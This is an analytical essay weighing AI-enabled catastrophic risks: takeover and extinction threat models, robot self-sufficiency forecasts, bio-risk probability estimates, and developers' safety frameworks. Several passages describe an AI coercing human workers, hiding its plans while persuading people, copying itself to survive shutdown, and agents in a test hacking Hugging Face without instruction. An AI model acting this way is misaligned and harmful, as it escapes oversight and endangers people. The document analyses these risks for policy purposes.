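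People could also give the AI its weapons. An AI that rebels early has to escape its owners and improve itself at the same time, while one whose owners want to dominate the world gets help with both. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore think a military project is more likely to produce the first dominant AI, which might turn on its owners later. This is the most plausible way for an AI attacker to use large numbers of missiles and armed drones, because it would not have to build them in secret.

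The argument is weaker for an AI that has limited goals or could get what it needed by trading. The need for secrecy also weakens it. Turchin and Denkenberger report computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that an AI probably wouldn't build its own military infrastructure, because people would notice. He thinks it would more likely seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small, perhaps biological.

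Others doubt that the most urgent military danger involves physical weapons. MINT's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises a 2025 argument by Dubber and Lazar about AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations from start to finish. Such an agent can use hacking to keep itself running as well as to cause harm. Unlike a tank, it can copy itself, spread its computing across many machines and keep its data in several places, so destroying one server would not stop it.

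### Factories, power and robots

An AI that killed everyone would soon stop working if it still depended on people to repair power lines and make chips. Ajeya Cotra of METR uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. They would need robots, mines, power plants and chip factories, and the ability to repair them.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about when this might happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

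Lee's main reason is that physical machines improve more slowly than software. He once wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later they still hadn't, although the basic machine already worked. Humanoid robots also lack the touch and durability of a human hand, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is of little use. Cotra thinks the robots' "brains" are the bigger problem, and she expects those to improve quickly.

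Some simple arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, the total after n years is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

This gives about 10 million robots after ten years and 100 million after a little more than 13, if none break. Cotra talks about needing millions of bodies, so this growth rate could be enough for her forecast. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, and he doesn't think a good enough prototype exists. Their forecasts therefore depend on how many robots an AI population needs, whether current robots are good enough prototypes, and how fast factories can grow.

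Tacit knowledge matters here too. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might do without humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines, which would bring back something like Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario.

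An AI could be dangerous before it is fully self-sufficient. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects AI to direct human workers before robot factories become fully autonomous, because directing workers requires only better thinking, not better machines. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could try to coerce or recruit that many. Lee agrees that an AI-run society with human workers could come at least a decade before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would need far more than thousands of people.

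This objection is strong against scenarios in which an AI kills everyone soon and keeps operating without people, but much weaker against scenarios of destruction in general. A badly designed AI might attack without a workable plan for its own survival, and Turchin and Denkenberger warn that autonomous weapons could keep killing after the AI that controlled them had stopped.

### RAND's study of extinction

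RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examined whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for AI to wipe out, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

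| Route | What an AI system would have to do | Why extinction would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Launch the world's nuclear weapons or cause people to launch them | Even the whole stockpile, more than 12,000 warheads, would probably leave survivors |
| Pathogens | Bring about a far deadlier outbreak than any known plague and spread it worldwide | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI could reach them too |
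| Geoengineering | Have factories release enormous amounts of gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does | The AI would have to control the factories and hide what they were doing |

Extinction is a very demanding standard. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not meet it. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people would leave 820,000 alive, and Vermeer's team thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species.

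Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control the relevant physical systems, be able to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and be able to keep operating without human support. Persuasion would help the AI gain access to weapons but would not itself kill anyone. The last requirement is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency, since the AI would have to kill the remaining survivors after society had collapsed.

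The study found extinction extremely hard to bring about but could not rule it out. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer considers pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI could still do considerable damage if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. Although that article calls the work a wargame, RAND's researchers analysed scenarios on paper, so their findings are reasoned judgements rather than experimental results.

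RAND also examined only dangers that people already understand. Yudkowsky and Soares expect much of an advanced AI's power to come from new technology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare us to a scientist in 1850 trying to guess the inventions of the next century. This is a reasonable objection to treating RAND's three routes as a complete list. But it doesn't support a shift toward biology in particular, because nobody can say whether an unknown weapon would be biological, conventional or something else.

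### A real unauthorised attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used only software to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is strong evidence that AI systems can attack a real organisation without being told to, and it makes the hacking steps in earlier writers' hypothetical scenarios more plausible.

The break-in is very weak evidence about lethal harm. The agents did not injure anyone, and they did not need to run a laboratory, control a weapon or survive without human support. The break-in also does not show that AI systems prefer hacking to violence. The agents were in a hacking evaluation and had only software to work with, so any attack they made had to be informational.

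### Possible routes and probabilities

A scenario can show that a route is possible without showing that it is likely. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of potential causes, says that extinction "cannot be ruled out" and separately reports experts' judgements of likelihood where they exist. An event that "cannot be ruled out" could have a 10% chance of happening or a one-in-a-billion chance.

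The probability that an AI deliberately destroys humanity is the probability that it tries, multiplied by the probability that it succeeds if it tries. Karnofsky and RAND mostly discuss the probability of success. If an attempt would have a 10% chance of success, the overall risk is 5% when the chance of an attempt is 50%, but 1 in 100,000 when the chance of an attempt is 1 in 10,000. Karnofsky's argument is consistent with either figure.

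Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. A story with a named AI, a rented server and a bribed laboratory assistant is easier to picture than a general warning, but it is less likely to come true exactly as told, because every added detail is something else that has to happen. However, disproving one story does little to reduce the total risk if there are many other routes to an attack. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. Nobody knows how many routes there are or how likely each one is, so any estimate of the probability of this kind of attack rests largely on judgement.

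## Expert surveys, forecasts and expected deaths

When there are no past cases to count, researchers can ask experts for probabilities. Experts give a man-made epidemic a low probability. But multiplying that probability by the deaths a large epidemic could cause can give an expected death toll higher than the number of people terrorists kill in a year, almost all of them with conventional weapons. The result depends largely on how deadly we assume the epidemic would be.

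### What 272 experts feared

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The participants came from 37 countries, and each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk. The researchers invited some directly, found others through colleagues and professional networks, and let others volunteer. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey.

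The survey's three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before AI models had taken over any of AISI's simulated networks. It covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those they claimed to know about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on that scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

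| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

"False information" here means AI misleading people by accident. Deliberate disinformation and influence was not in the top five for severity, but 22.1% of all the experts put it among the three risks that worried them most. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and concentration of power (23.5%) were chosen more often.

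The survey provides little evidence about a shift between weapons, because its "weapons and cyberattacks" category combines malware, autonomous weapons, explosives and CBRN weapons. An expert who feared only drones could have given the same answers as one who feared only engineered viruses. The "dangerous capabilities" category overlaps with this one, since it includes an AI system's ability to hack, persuade and help develop weapons. The definition of a catastrophe makes the answers even harder to interpret, because a cyberattack that cost slightly more than ten times as much as NotPetya would qualify without killing anyone.

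The probabilities themselves look high. Even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, including people's exposure to toxic content. Without those precautions, 18 risks reached 10%. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least

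1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The researchers warn against this kind of reading, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts were never asked for a combined probability. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages, which may partly reflect how worried the experts were.

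### Forecasts of a man-made epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of a much narrower question. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test by early 2026.

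The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. They put the annual risk at 1.25% in that world, or 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to get round and the law required DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders. The estimated reduction to 0.4% is therefore from 1.25%, not from 1.5%.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed a new panel of 77 people after o3 had passed the test. The panel's median estimate of the annual risk was still 0.3%, which doesn't support the conclusion that the risk is now 1.5%.

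One possible explanation is that the first panel assumed an AI system that matched virologists could also guide a beginner through the laboratory work. Hong's laboratory trial gave reason to doubt that. When 65 members of the second panel learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecasts of an epidemic, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. They gave 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. The 1.5% therefore makes more sense as a forecast for a world where AI gives a lot of practical help than as an estimate of today's risk.

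These figures cover more than biological attacks. Parry and colleagues count laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, and they include outbreaks that do $1 trillion in damage even if fewer than 100,000 people die. The chance of a deliberate epidemic must therefore be lower, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

### Multiplying probability by deaths

If p is the annual probability of an epidemic and H is the average number of people it would kill, the expected deaths per year are p × H. For comparison, the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths in 2,944 terrorist incidents in 2025. The percentages in brackets are the epidemic's expected deaths as a share of the sum of those expected deaths and the 5,582 terrorism deaths.

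| Average deaths in an epidemic | Expected deaths a year at 0.3% | Expected deaths a year at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 (5%) | 1,500 (21%) |
| 1 million | 3,000 (35%) | 15,000 (73%) |
| 10 million | 30,000 (84%) | 150,000 (96%) |

Terrorism causes more expected deaths than an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, at either probability, but far fewer than one that would kill 10 million. The two are equal when H = 5,582 / p, where H is the epidemic's death toll and p is its probability. H is then about 1.9 million at 0.3% and 370,000 at 1.5%.

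A weapon's share of expected deaths has almost nothing to do with how often attackers choose it. Binder's data suggest about two plots or attacks a year with biological agents other than toxins, which is less than 0.1% of the nearly 3,000 terrorist incidents. Biological weapons could account for most of the expected deaths even if attackers used guns and bombs in almost every attack.

AI does not account for the whole 0.3% either. People could cause epidemics before chatbots existed, so the evidence for a shift is the difference between the columns. If an epidemic would kill 10 million people, biology already accounts for 84% of total expected deaths at the lower probability, and AI's help raises that only to 96%. If it would kill 100,000, AI's help raises biology's share from 5% to 21%, but terrorism still accounts for most of the deaths. AI therefore has less room to raise biology's share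 when epidemics are assumed to be deadlier.

AI might also make terrorism deadlier. Tricia Bacon guessed that it improves some activities of some groups by 5% to 20%. If every group killed 5% to 20% more people, terrorism would cause roughly 280 to 1,100 more deaths a year. The rise in epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5% adds 1,200 expected deaths if an epidemic kills 100,000 people, which is close to the top of that range, and 120,000 if it kills 10 million.

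Terrorism is also a small part of conventional violence. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded almost 160,000 deaths in wars and other organised violence in 2024, slightly more than the largest figure in the table. Comparing epidemics with terrorism makes sense for judging what terrorists might do, but a comparison of what is most likely to kill people should include wars.

### How deadly would it be?

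The forecasts cover every epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The top row of the table assumes that each one kills barely more than that, which is too optimistic. The bottom row assumes an average of 10 million deaths per epidemic, which the forecasts don't support either.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) compared several ways to estimate the average death toll. Most gave between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. At an annual probability of 0.3%, that is 3,000 to 13,500 expected deaths a year, a range that includes the terrorism figure. But much of the average came from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without such epidemics, the averages fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million, or 1,200 to 3,300 expected deaths a year at the same probability, which is below the terrorism figure.

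Historical epidemics have roughly followed a Pareto distribution, in which most events are fairly small and a few are enormous. If the smallest epidemic we count kills 100,000 people, the chance that one kills more than x is

(100,000 / x)^α

A lower α means a greater chance of a huge epidemic. The values of α below are invented, and the averages cap deaths at the world's population.

| α | Chance that an epidemic kills over 10 million | Average deaths | Expected deaths a year at 1.5% |
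|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 300,000 | 4,500 |
| 1.1 | 0.6% | 780,000 | 11,700 |

The first result is below the number of terrorism deaths and the second is about twice as high. To choose between them, we would need to know whether 1 epidemic in 1,000 or 6 in 1,000 kills over 10 million people. There have been far too few large epidemics to tell, and an engineered one might not follow the historical pattern.

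Righetti's own estimate covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause on purpose. He puts the annual probability at 0.15%, with 2,000 expected deaths. He estimates that these figures would rise to 1.0% and 14,000 if AI gave many more science graduates the laboratory skills and helped with planning, and nobody added new safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians, though they had read his reasoning first.

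His 2,000 is the median of many simulated results, and his 90% range runs from 146 to 35,000. The average of such lopsided results is well above the median. If they follow a lognormal distribution, a common assumption for quantities that vary this much, the average is about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year. Expected harm is an average, so 8,000 is the better figure to compare with 5,582. By that measure, lone biological attackers would already be a greater danger than all the world's terrorists were in 2025. Using the median instead would make them less than half as dangerous.

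In Righetti's model, expected deaths also depend heavily on how many people want to attack. If AI raised science graduates' chance of making a virus to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year but their skills stayed the same, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000. An AI system that made biology easier and thereby persuaded more people to attempt an attack would therefore do much more damage than one that only made biology easier.

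### How far to trust the probabilities

Forecasts varied widely around the median of 0.3%. A quarter of the second panel gave a probability of 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more. If an epidemic would kill 10 million people, the first group's forecasts imply at most 500 expected deaths a year, and the second group's imply at least 100,000. The comparison can therefore depend as much on the probability as on the severity.

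Experience won't settle the disagreement soon, because it would take about 190 consecutive years without such an epidemic to favour an annual probability of 0.3% over 1.5% by ten to one. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that weather forecasters seem to judge their own uncertainty particularly well, and links this kind of skill to frequent feedback. People who forecast engineered epidemics get almost no feedback.

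Experts do get feedback on related questions. AI matched virologists on a test at least five years earlier than they predicted, but it helped novices in the laboratory less than they expected. The first error suggests that AI could become dangerous sooner than experts think, while the second suggests that high test scores may indicate less danger than they fear. So it would be wrong to raise every forecast just because experts have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

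Subject knowledge didn't help much in predicting the laboratory trial's results. The median virologist predicted a 40% success rate with AI, while the median superforecaster predicted 16%, much closer to the actual 5%. These groups were small, and the gap could be due to chance. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament also mostly gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median epidemic risk of 0.18%, and lowered it to 0.10% once they knew the results. The lower figure implies 10,000 expected deaths a year if an epidemic would kill 10 million people, or 100 if it would kill 100,000.

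Vivid scenarios can distort both numbers. O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes an exercise in which senior leaders responded to a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with AI's help and that killed 60 million people. Multiplying 60 million by 0.3% would overstate the risk, giving 180,000 expected deaths a year, because the 0.3% covers all epidemics above 100,000 deaths and most would be much smaller. If one in 100 of these epidemics killed 60 million people, epidemics of that size would add 1,800 expected deaths a year.

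### The dispute over rare disasters

Sceptics can argue that a number this uncertain should not outweigh thousands of actual deaths. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on how AI might increase biological risk was at an early stage and often speculative or weak in its methods. The evidence has since improved, but the probability of an epidemic is still a matter of opinion. The method can also be abused, because anyone free to choose both a tiny probability and an enormous death toll can make almost any danger look more important than terrorism.

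A low annual risk is a poor reason to neglect a disaster, because the risk adds up over time. An annual risk of 0.3% becomes about a 14% chance over 50 years, and 1.5% becomes 53%. BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* counts only seven sudden or prolonged disasters since 1900 that killed more than 10 million people, including the 1918 flu, HIV/AIDS and Covid-19. Nobody is known to have started any of these pandemics on purpose, so they show how much harm a disease can do but not how likely an attack is. Refusing to estimate the probability doesn't help, because a government that spends nothing on prevention is still acting as if the risk were close to zero.

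The experts thought that better AI safeguards and DNA screening could reduce the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% in the scenario where AI helps half of non-experts. Even if an epidemic would kill only 100,000 people, that reduction would prevent 850 expected deaths a year, about 15 times the 57 people terrorists killed in Western countries in 2025. If these measures are cheap, a government could reasonably pay for them without believing that biology is now a greater threat than guns and bombs. It would need much better evidence to justify funding them by taking police officers off conventional terrorism.

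## How threat models weigh the three kinds of attack

Governments use threat models to compare kinds of attack when they make choices such as how to divide a budget between DNA screening and bomb detection. AI companies use them to decide which dangerous abilities to test for before they release a model. But the main frameworks for AI assess each kind of attack separately, so they can't show attackers moving from one kind to another.

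### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula that is common in American national security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers who might attack, what they intend and what they can do. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that would let them succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. If we read threat as the number of attempts (N), vulnerability as each attempt's chance of success (P) and consequence as the deaths from a success (H), multiplying the three gives the formula N × P × H.

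The threat of a bombing in a crowded market depends on how many people want to carry one out and can build a working device. The market is more vulnerable if guards would not notice someone leaving a bag. The consequence depends on the size of the crowd and how quickly ambulances arrive, but most of the harm is done in seconds. Police can estimate all of this from past bombings.

In an attack with a contagious virus, the threat comes from the few people who want an epidemic and can do the laboratory work. Vulnerabilities include DNA suppliers that don't check their customers and a population without immunity. The consequence depends on how fast the virus spreads and how fast governments respond after the release. The Federation of American Scientists uses polio to show that defenders can sharply reduce the risk from a virus without eliminating it. Mass vaccination left far fewer people who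 could catch polio or pass it on.

The numbers below are invented.

| | Market bombing | Release of a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Threat (attempts a year) | 20 | 0.01, or one a century |
| Vulnerability (chance of success) | 50% | 0.1% |
| Consequence (deaths from a success) | 4 | 1 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 40 | 10 |

Bombing's expected toll is four times the virus's, but AI has less room to increase it by making attacks more likely to succeed. Even if every bombing succeeded, the expected toll would only double to 80, while the virus's could in principle rise a thousandfold before its chance of success reached 100%. AI could also help someone build a bigger bomb, which would raise the consequence of an attack rather than its chance of success.

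Analysts can mistakenly count AI's help twice. The Federation of American Scientists treats an attacker's abilities as part of the threat, but a more able attacker is also more likely to succeed. Doubling both the threat and the chance of success quadruples the estimated risk, which is correct only if AI both draws in twice as many attackers and doubles each one's chance of success.

A deeper problem with the formula is that "threat actors adapt". The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges this and treats the formula as a rule of thumb. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the criticism in detail in 2008. Suppose a city has two railway stations, and an attack would succeed 10% of the time at one and 90% of the time at the other. The average is 50%, so an analyst who expects ten attacks might predict five successes. But attackers who know the stations will all choose the weaker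 one and succeed about nine times. If the city then secures that station, they may go somewhere the analyst never considered. Cox recommended models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

### How a danger gets onto the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for the abilities that the company tracks most closely:

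- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021, at least at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could prevent it once the process had begun.

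Three areas met these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons on a second list, for further research, partly because nobody can fully study how to build a nuclear weapon without classified information.

Most conventional attacks would fail the severity condition. The attacks of 11 September 2001 would pass it, but hardly any other terrorist attack would. It is less clear whether conventional attacks would count as "net new". Bombs are old, but if AI let a novice build one that used to require an experienced team, this ability would arguably be new for that kind of attacker.

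Severity also affects what OpenAI tests for within a category. It tests mainly for biological abilities, because a biological attack could be worse, and uses the results to estimate chemical weapons abilities too. Yet about three quarters of CBRN terrorism is chemical. A model could plausibly be poor at virology and good at chemistry, and tests that concentrate on biology might miss this.

In May 2026 the company published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It defines a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, well above this lower threshold. But the framework has only four categories (cyberattack, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control), so it excludes conventional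 weapons, such as a truck bomb built with a chatbot's advice, however many people they kill.

Anthropic describes its equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy centers on "if-then" commitments, under which the company should apply stricter safeguards if a model can do something dangerous, such as help make biological weapons. The policy changes often; Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and issued another version in July (Anthropic, 2026).

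Google DeepMind identifies the ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum ability each would require. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers who sign it must always assess, and tells them to look for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence for governments and sets no thresholds.

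| Document | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Persuasion | Conventional weapons | Rule for including a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Yes | Yes | Dropped | No category | Five conditions, including severe and "net new" harm |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but exploratory | No category | Severe harm, within categories based on law |
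| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Yes | Under study, with no threshold (2024 version) | Not well enough understood to include (2024 version) | No category | An ability that could lead to catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No category | Minimum ability needed for severe harm |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No category | Large-scale harm specific to the most capable models |
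| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No chapter | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |

OpenAI's row will soon be out of date. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023. One of those models is GPT-6 Astra, the first that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity.

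Broader catalogues do include conventional weapons. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into a common scheme. It puts cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, high-yield explosives and CBRN weapons in one class and influence campaigns in another. The scheme is useful for checking whether a company has overlooked a risk, but it can't show a shift from explosives to viruses or hacking because all three are in the same class.

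### Persuasion goes out and comes back

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, CBRN weapons and models' ability to act on their own. The company removed persuasion on 15 April 2025. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as ways to show where a picture or video came from. OpenAI said it would handle the risk by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

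Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety and security experts disagreed about the update as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories, while others had concerns about the changes.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. It cited the risk that people could misuse a highly manipulative model to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It said the new category put its earlier research on manipulation into practice.

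Researchers can measure persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with thousands of people, so measurement doesn't explain the disagreement well. It is harder to decide whether changing someone's mind counts as severe harm. If a foreign government swings an election, nobody may die and the financial cost may be impossible to calculate, but voters could reasonably consider it a disaster. A definition of severe harm based on deaths and financial losses will tend to leave persuasion out, even if AI becomes very good at it.

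OpenAI has since brought persuasion back, at least formally, because the EU code requires it. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and thinks that watching for campaigns after release will often work better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable, because a test before release can't show how many people a campaign would reach. But unlike the cyber and CBRN categories, harmful manipulation has no levels that OpenAI can compare a new model against.

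### What usage rules cover

Companies' usage policies prohibit customers from seeking help with conventional weapons such as bombs, even though these frameworks don't cover them. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans help with developing, buying or using weapons, and mentions conventional weapons by name. Anthropic's policy has long banned weapons and explosives, and in 2025 the company added specific wording about high-yield explosives. Heath (2026) notes in *Closing the Gap* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all prohibit the use of their tools for terrorism.

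A company enforces a usage policy one conversation at a time, by training its models to refuse certain requests and by closing accounts. A catastrophic-risk threshold applies to the whole model, and if a model crosses one, the company may have to delay its release or restrict who can use it. A company can therefore forbid help with explosives without measuring how much more dangerous its newest model would make a bomber, and the usage policy would not delay the release even if the increase were large.

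### The complaint that companies watch the wrong weapons

Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026) that AI companies focus too much on weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives, so he thinks AI is most likely to cause physical harm by making those attacks more effective. He notes that the companies have recently hired CBRN specialists, and he sees much less effort on conventional weapons.

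Brobst compares pairs of similar attacks. He counts five deaths from the Boston Marathon bombing and 168 from the Oklahoma City bombing. A shooting in San Bernardino killed 14 people, while the Islamic State's attacks in Paris killed 130. He thinks the differences came largely from knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can help with. If AI turned one in twenty Boston-sized bombings into an Oklahoma-sized one, the average death toll would rise from 5 to about 13.

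The comparison probably overstates what AI could do. The San Bernardino attackers were a married couple, while the Islamic State sent three coordinated teams into Paris. Even with a better plan from a chatbot, the couple would still have lacked another seven or eight people willing to die. The Oklahoma City bombing is a better example because the main attacker had very little help, though he had been a soldier.

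Brobst recommends that companies give conventional threats about as much importance as CBRN, and consider how probable an attack is as well as how large. He also recommends that they work with police and intelligence agencies to find dangerous accounts, even when a user hasn't clearly broken the rules. The recommendation he considers most important is to strengthen safeguards around conventional weapons systems, particularly to stop AI from helping to translate technical manuals and design replacement parts. He imagines militants who capture a foreign machine gun and learn to use it by having AI translate the manual. Juelich's interviewees described Boko Haram commanders doing something very similar.

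Mechanics, farmers and engineers constantly ask for translated manuals and replacement parts, which makes it hard to filter out militants who ask for the same things. If one in a million people who make such requests is a militant, a filter that catches 90% of militants and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will block about 11,000 innocent people for each militant it stops. A filter that looked only for named military weapons would do much better, but a militant could get round it by not naming the weapon.

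Nathan Heath, writing for GNET, finds that none of the three big developers' risk frameworks treats terrorism as a separate risk area, though OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of CBRN weapons. He finds that governments do little better. The UK's AISI tests for criminal misuse without naming terrorism, and a proposed American law would require annual reports to Congress on terrorists' use of AI but would place no duties on developers.

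Testing has the same gap. Heath says no AI benchmark specifically covered terrorism and violent extremism until Tech Against Terrorism announced one in July 2026. Before that, the main public tests were two one-off academic exercises, one with 2,250 requests and one with 3,840 prompts. Both found that safeguards failed at meaningful rates. Heath wants regular tests with outside experts, a channel for companies and governments to share intelligence on how terrorists use AI, and permanent staff in government institutes to do this work. He runs a company that turns such tests into governance advice and works as a tester for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he knows the field well but has a commercial interest in more testing.

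Brobst and Heath are asking for different categories. Conventional weapons are a means of attack, while terrorism is defined by who attacks and why. Propaganda and recruitment would fall only under terrorism, and a school shooter with no political aim only under conventional weapons. A conventional weapons category would fit more easily into the existing frameworks, which mostly sort risks by what a model can do.

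### The case for putting severity first

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures address many smaller harms. The expected-deaths calculation gives this reasoning some support, if an epidemic would be deadly enough.

Threats also differ in how much a developer can limit the harm after a first attack. If a model helps bombers, its developer can study the cases and tighten the safeguards, making the model less useful to the next attacker. The attack is still terrible for the first victims, but the harm is limited. If a model helps someone release a contagious virus, the disease would keep spreading even if the developer changed the model within hours. It makes sense to test most rigorously for dangers that nobody can correct afterwards, before a model is released.

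Police forces and armies already spend heavily on stopping bombers. For a novice who needs patient, expert help with virology, an AI model may be the only source, so the developer's decision about whether to allow that help matters more than it does for bombs.

These arguments justify putting biology first, but not leaving conventional weapons out. A threshold for single incidents misses harm that builds up across many. If AI contributed to 200 attacks that killed 20 people each, 4,000 people would die without any one incident reaching even the lower threshold of 50 deaths. In OpenAI's framework, the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons refers to the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks as well as their size. A similar threshold for conventional weapons could cover models that would make mass-casualty bombings markedly more frequent.

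Governments already assess common and rare attacks together. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes a reasonable worst case for each risk and rates its likelihood and impact on separate five-point scales. It covers terrorist attacks in public places, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks of several sizes. Officials can then compare risks by both likelihood and impact instead of considering only the worst ones. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Threat Assessment 2025* focuses particularly on lone attackers and small groups who strike with little warning.

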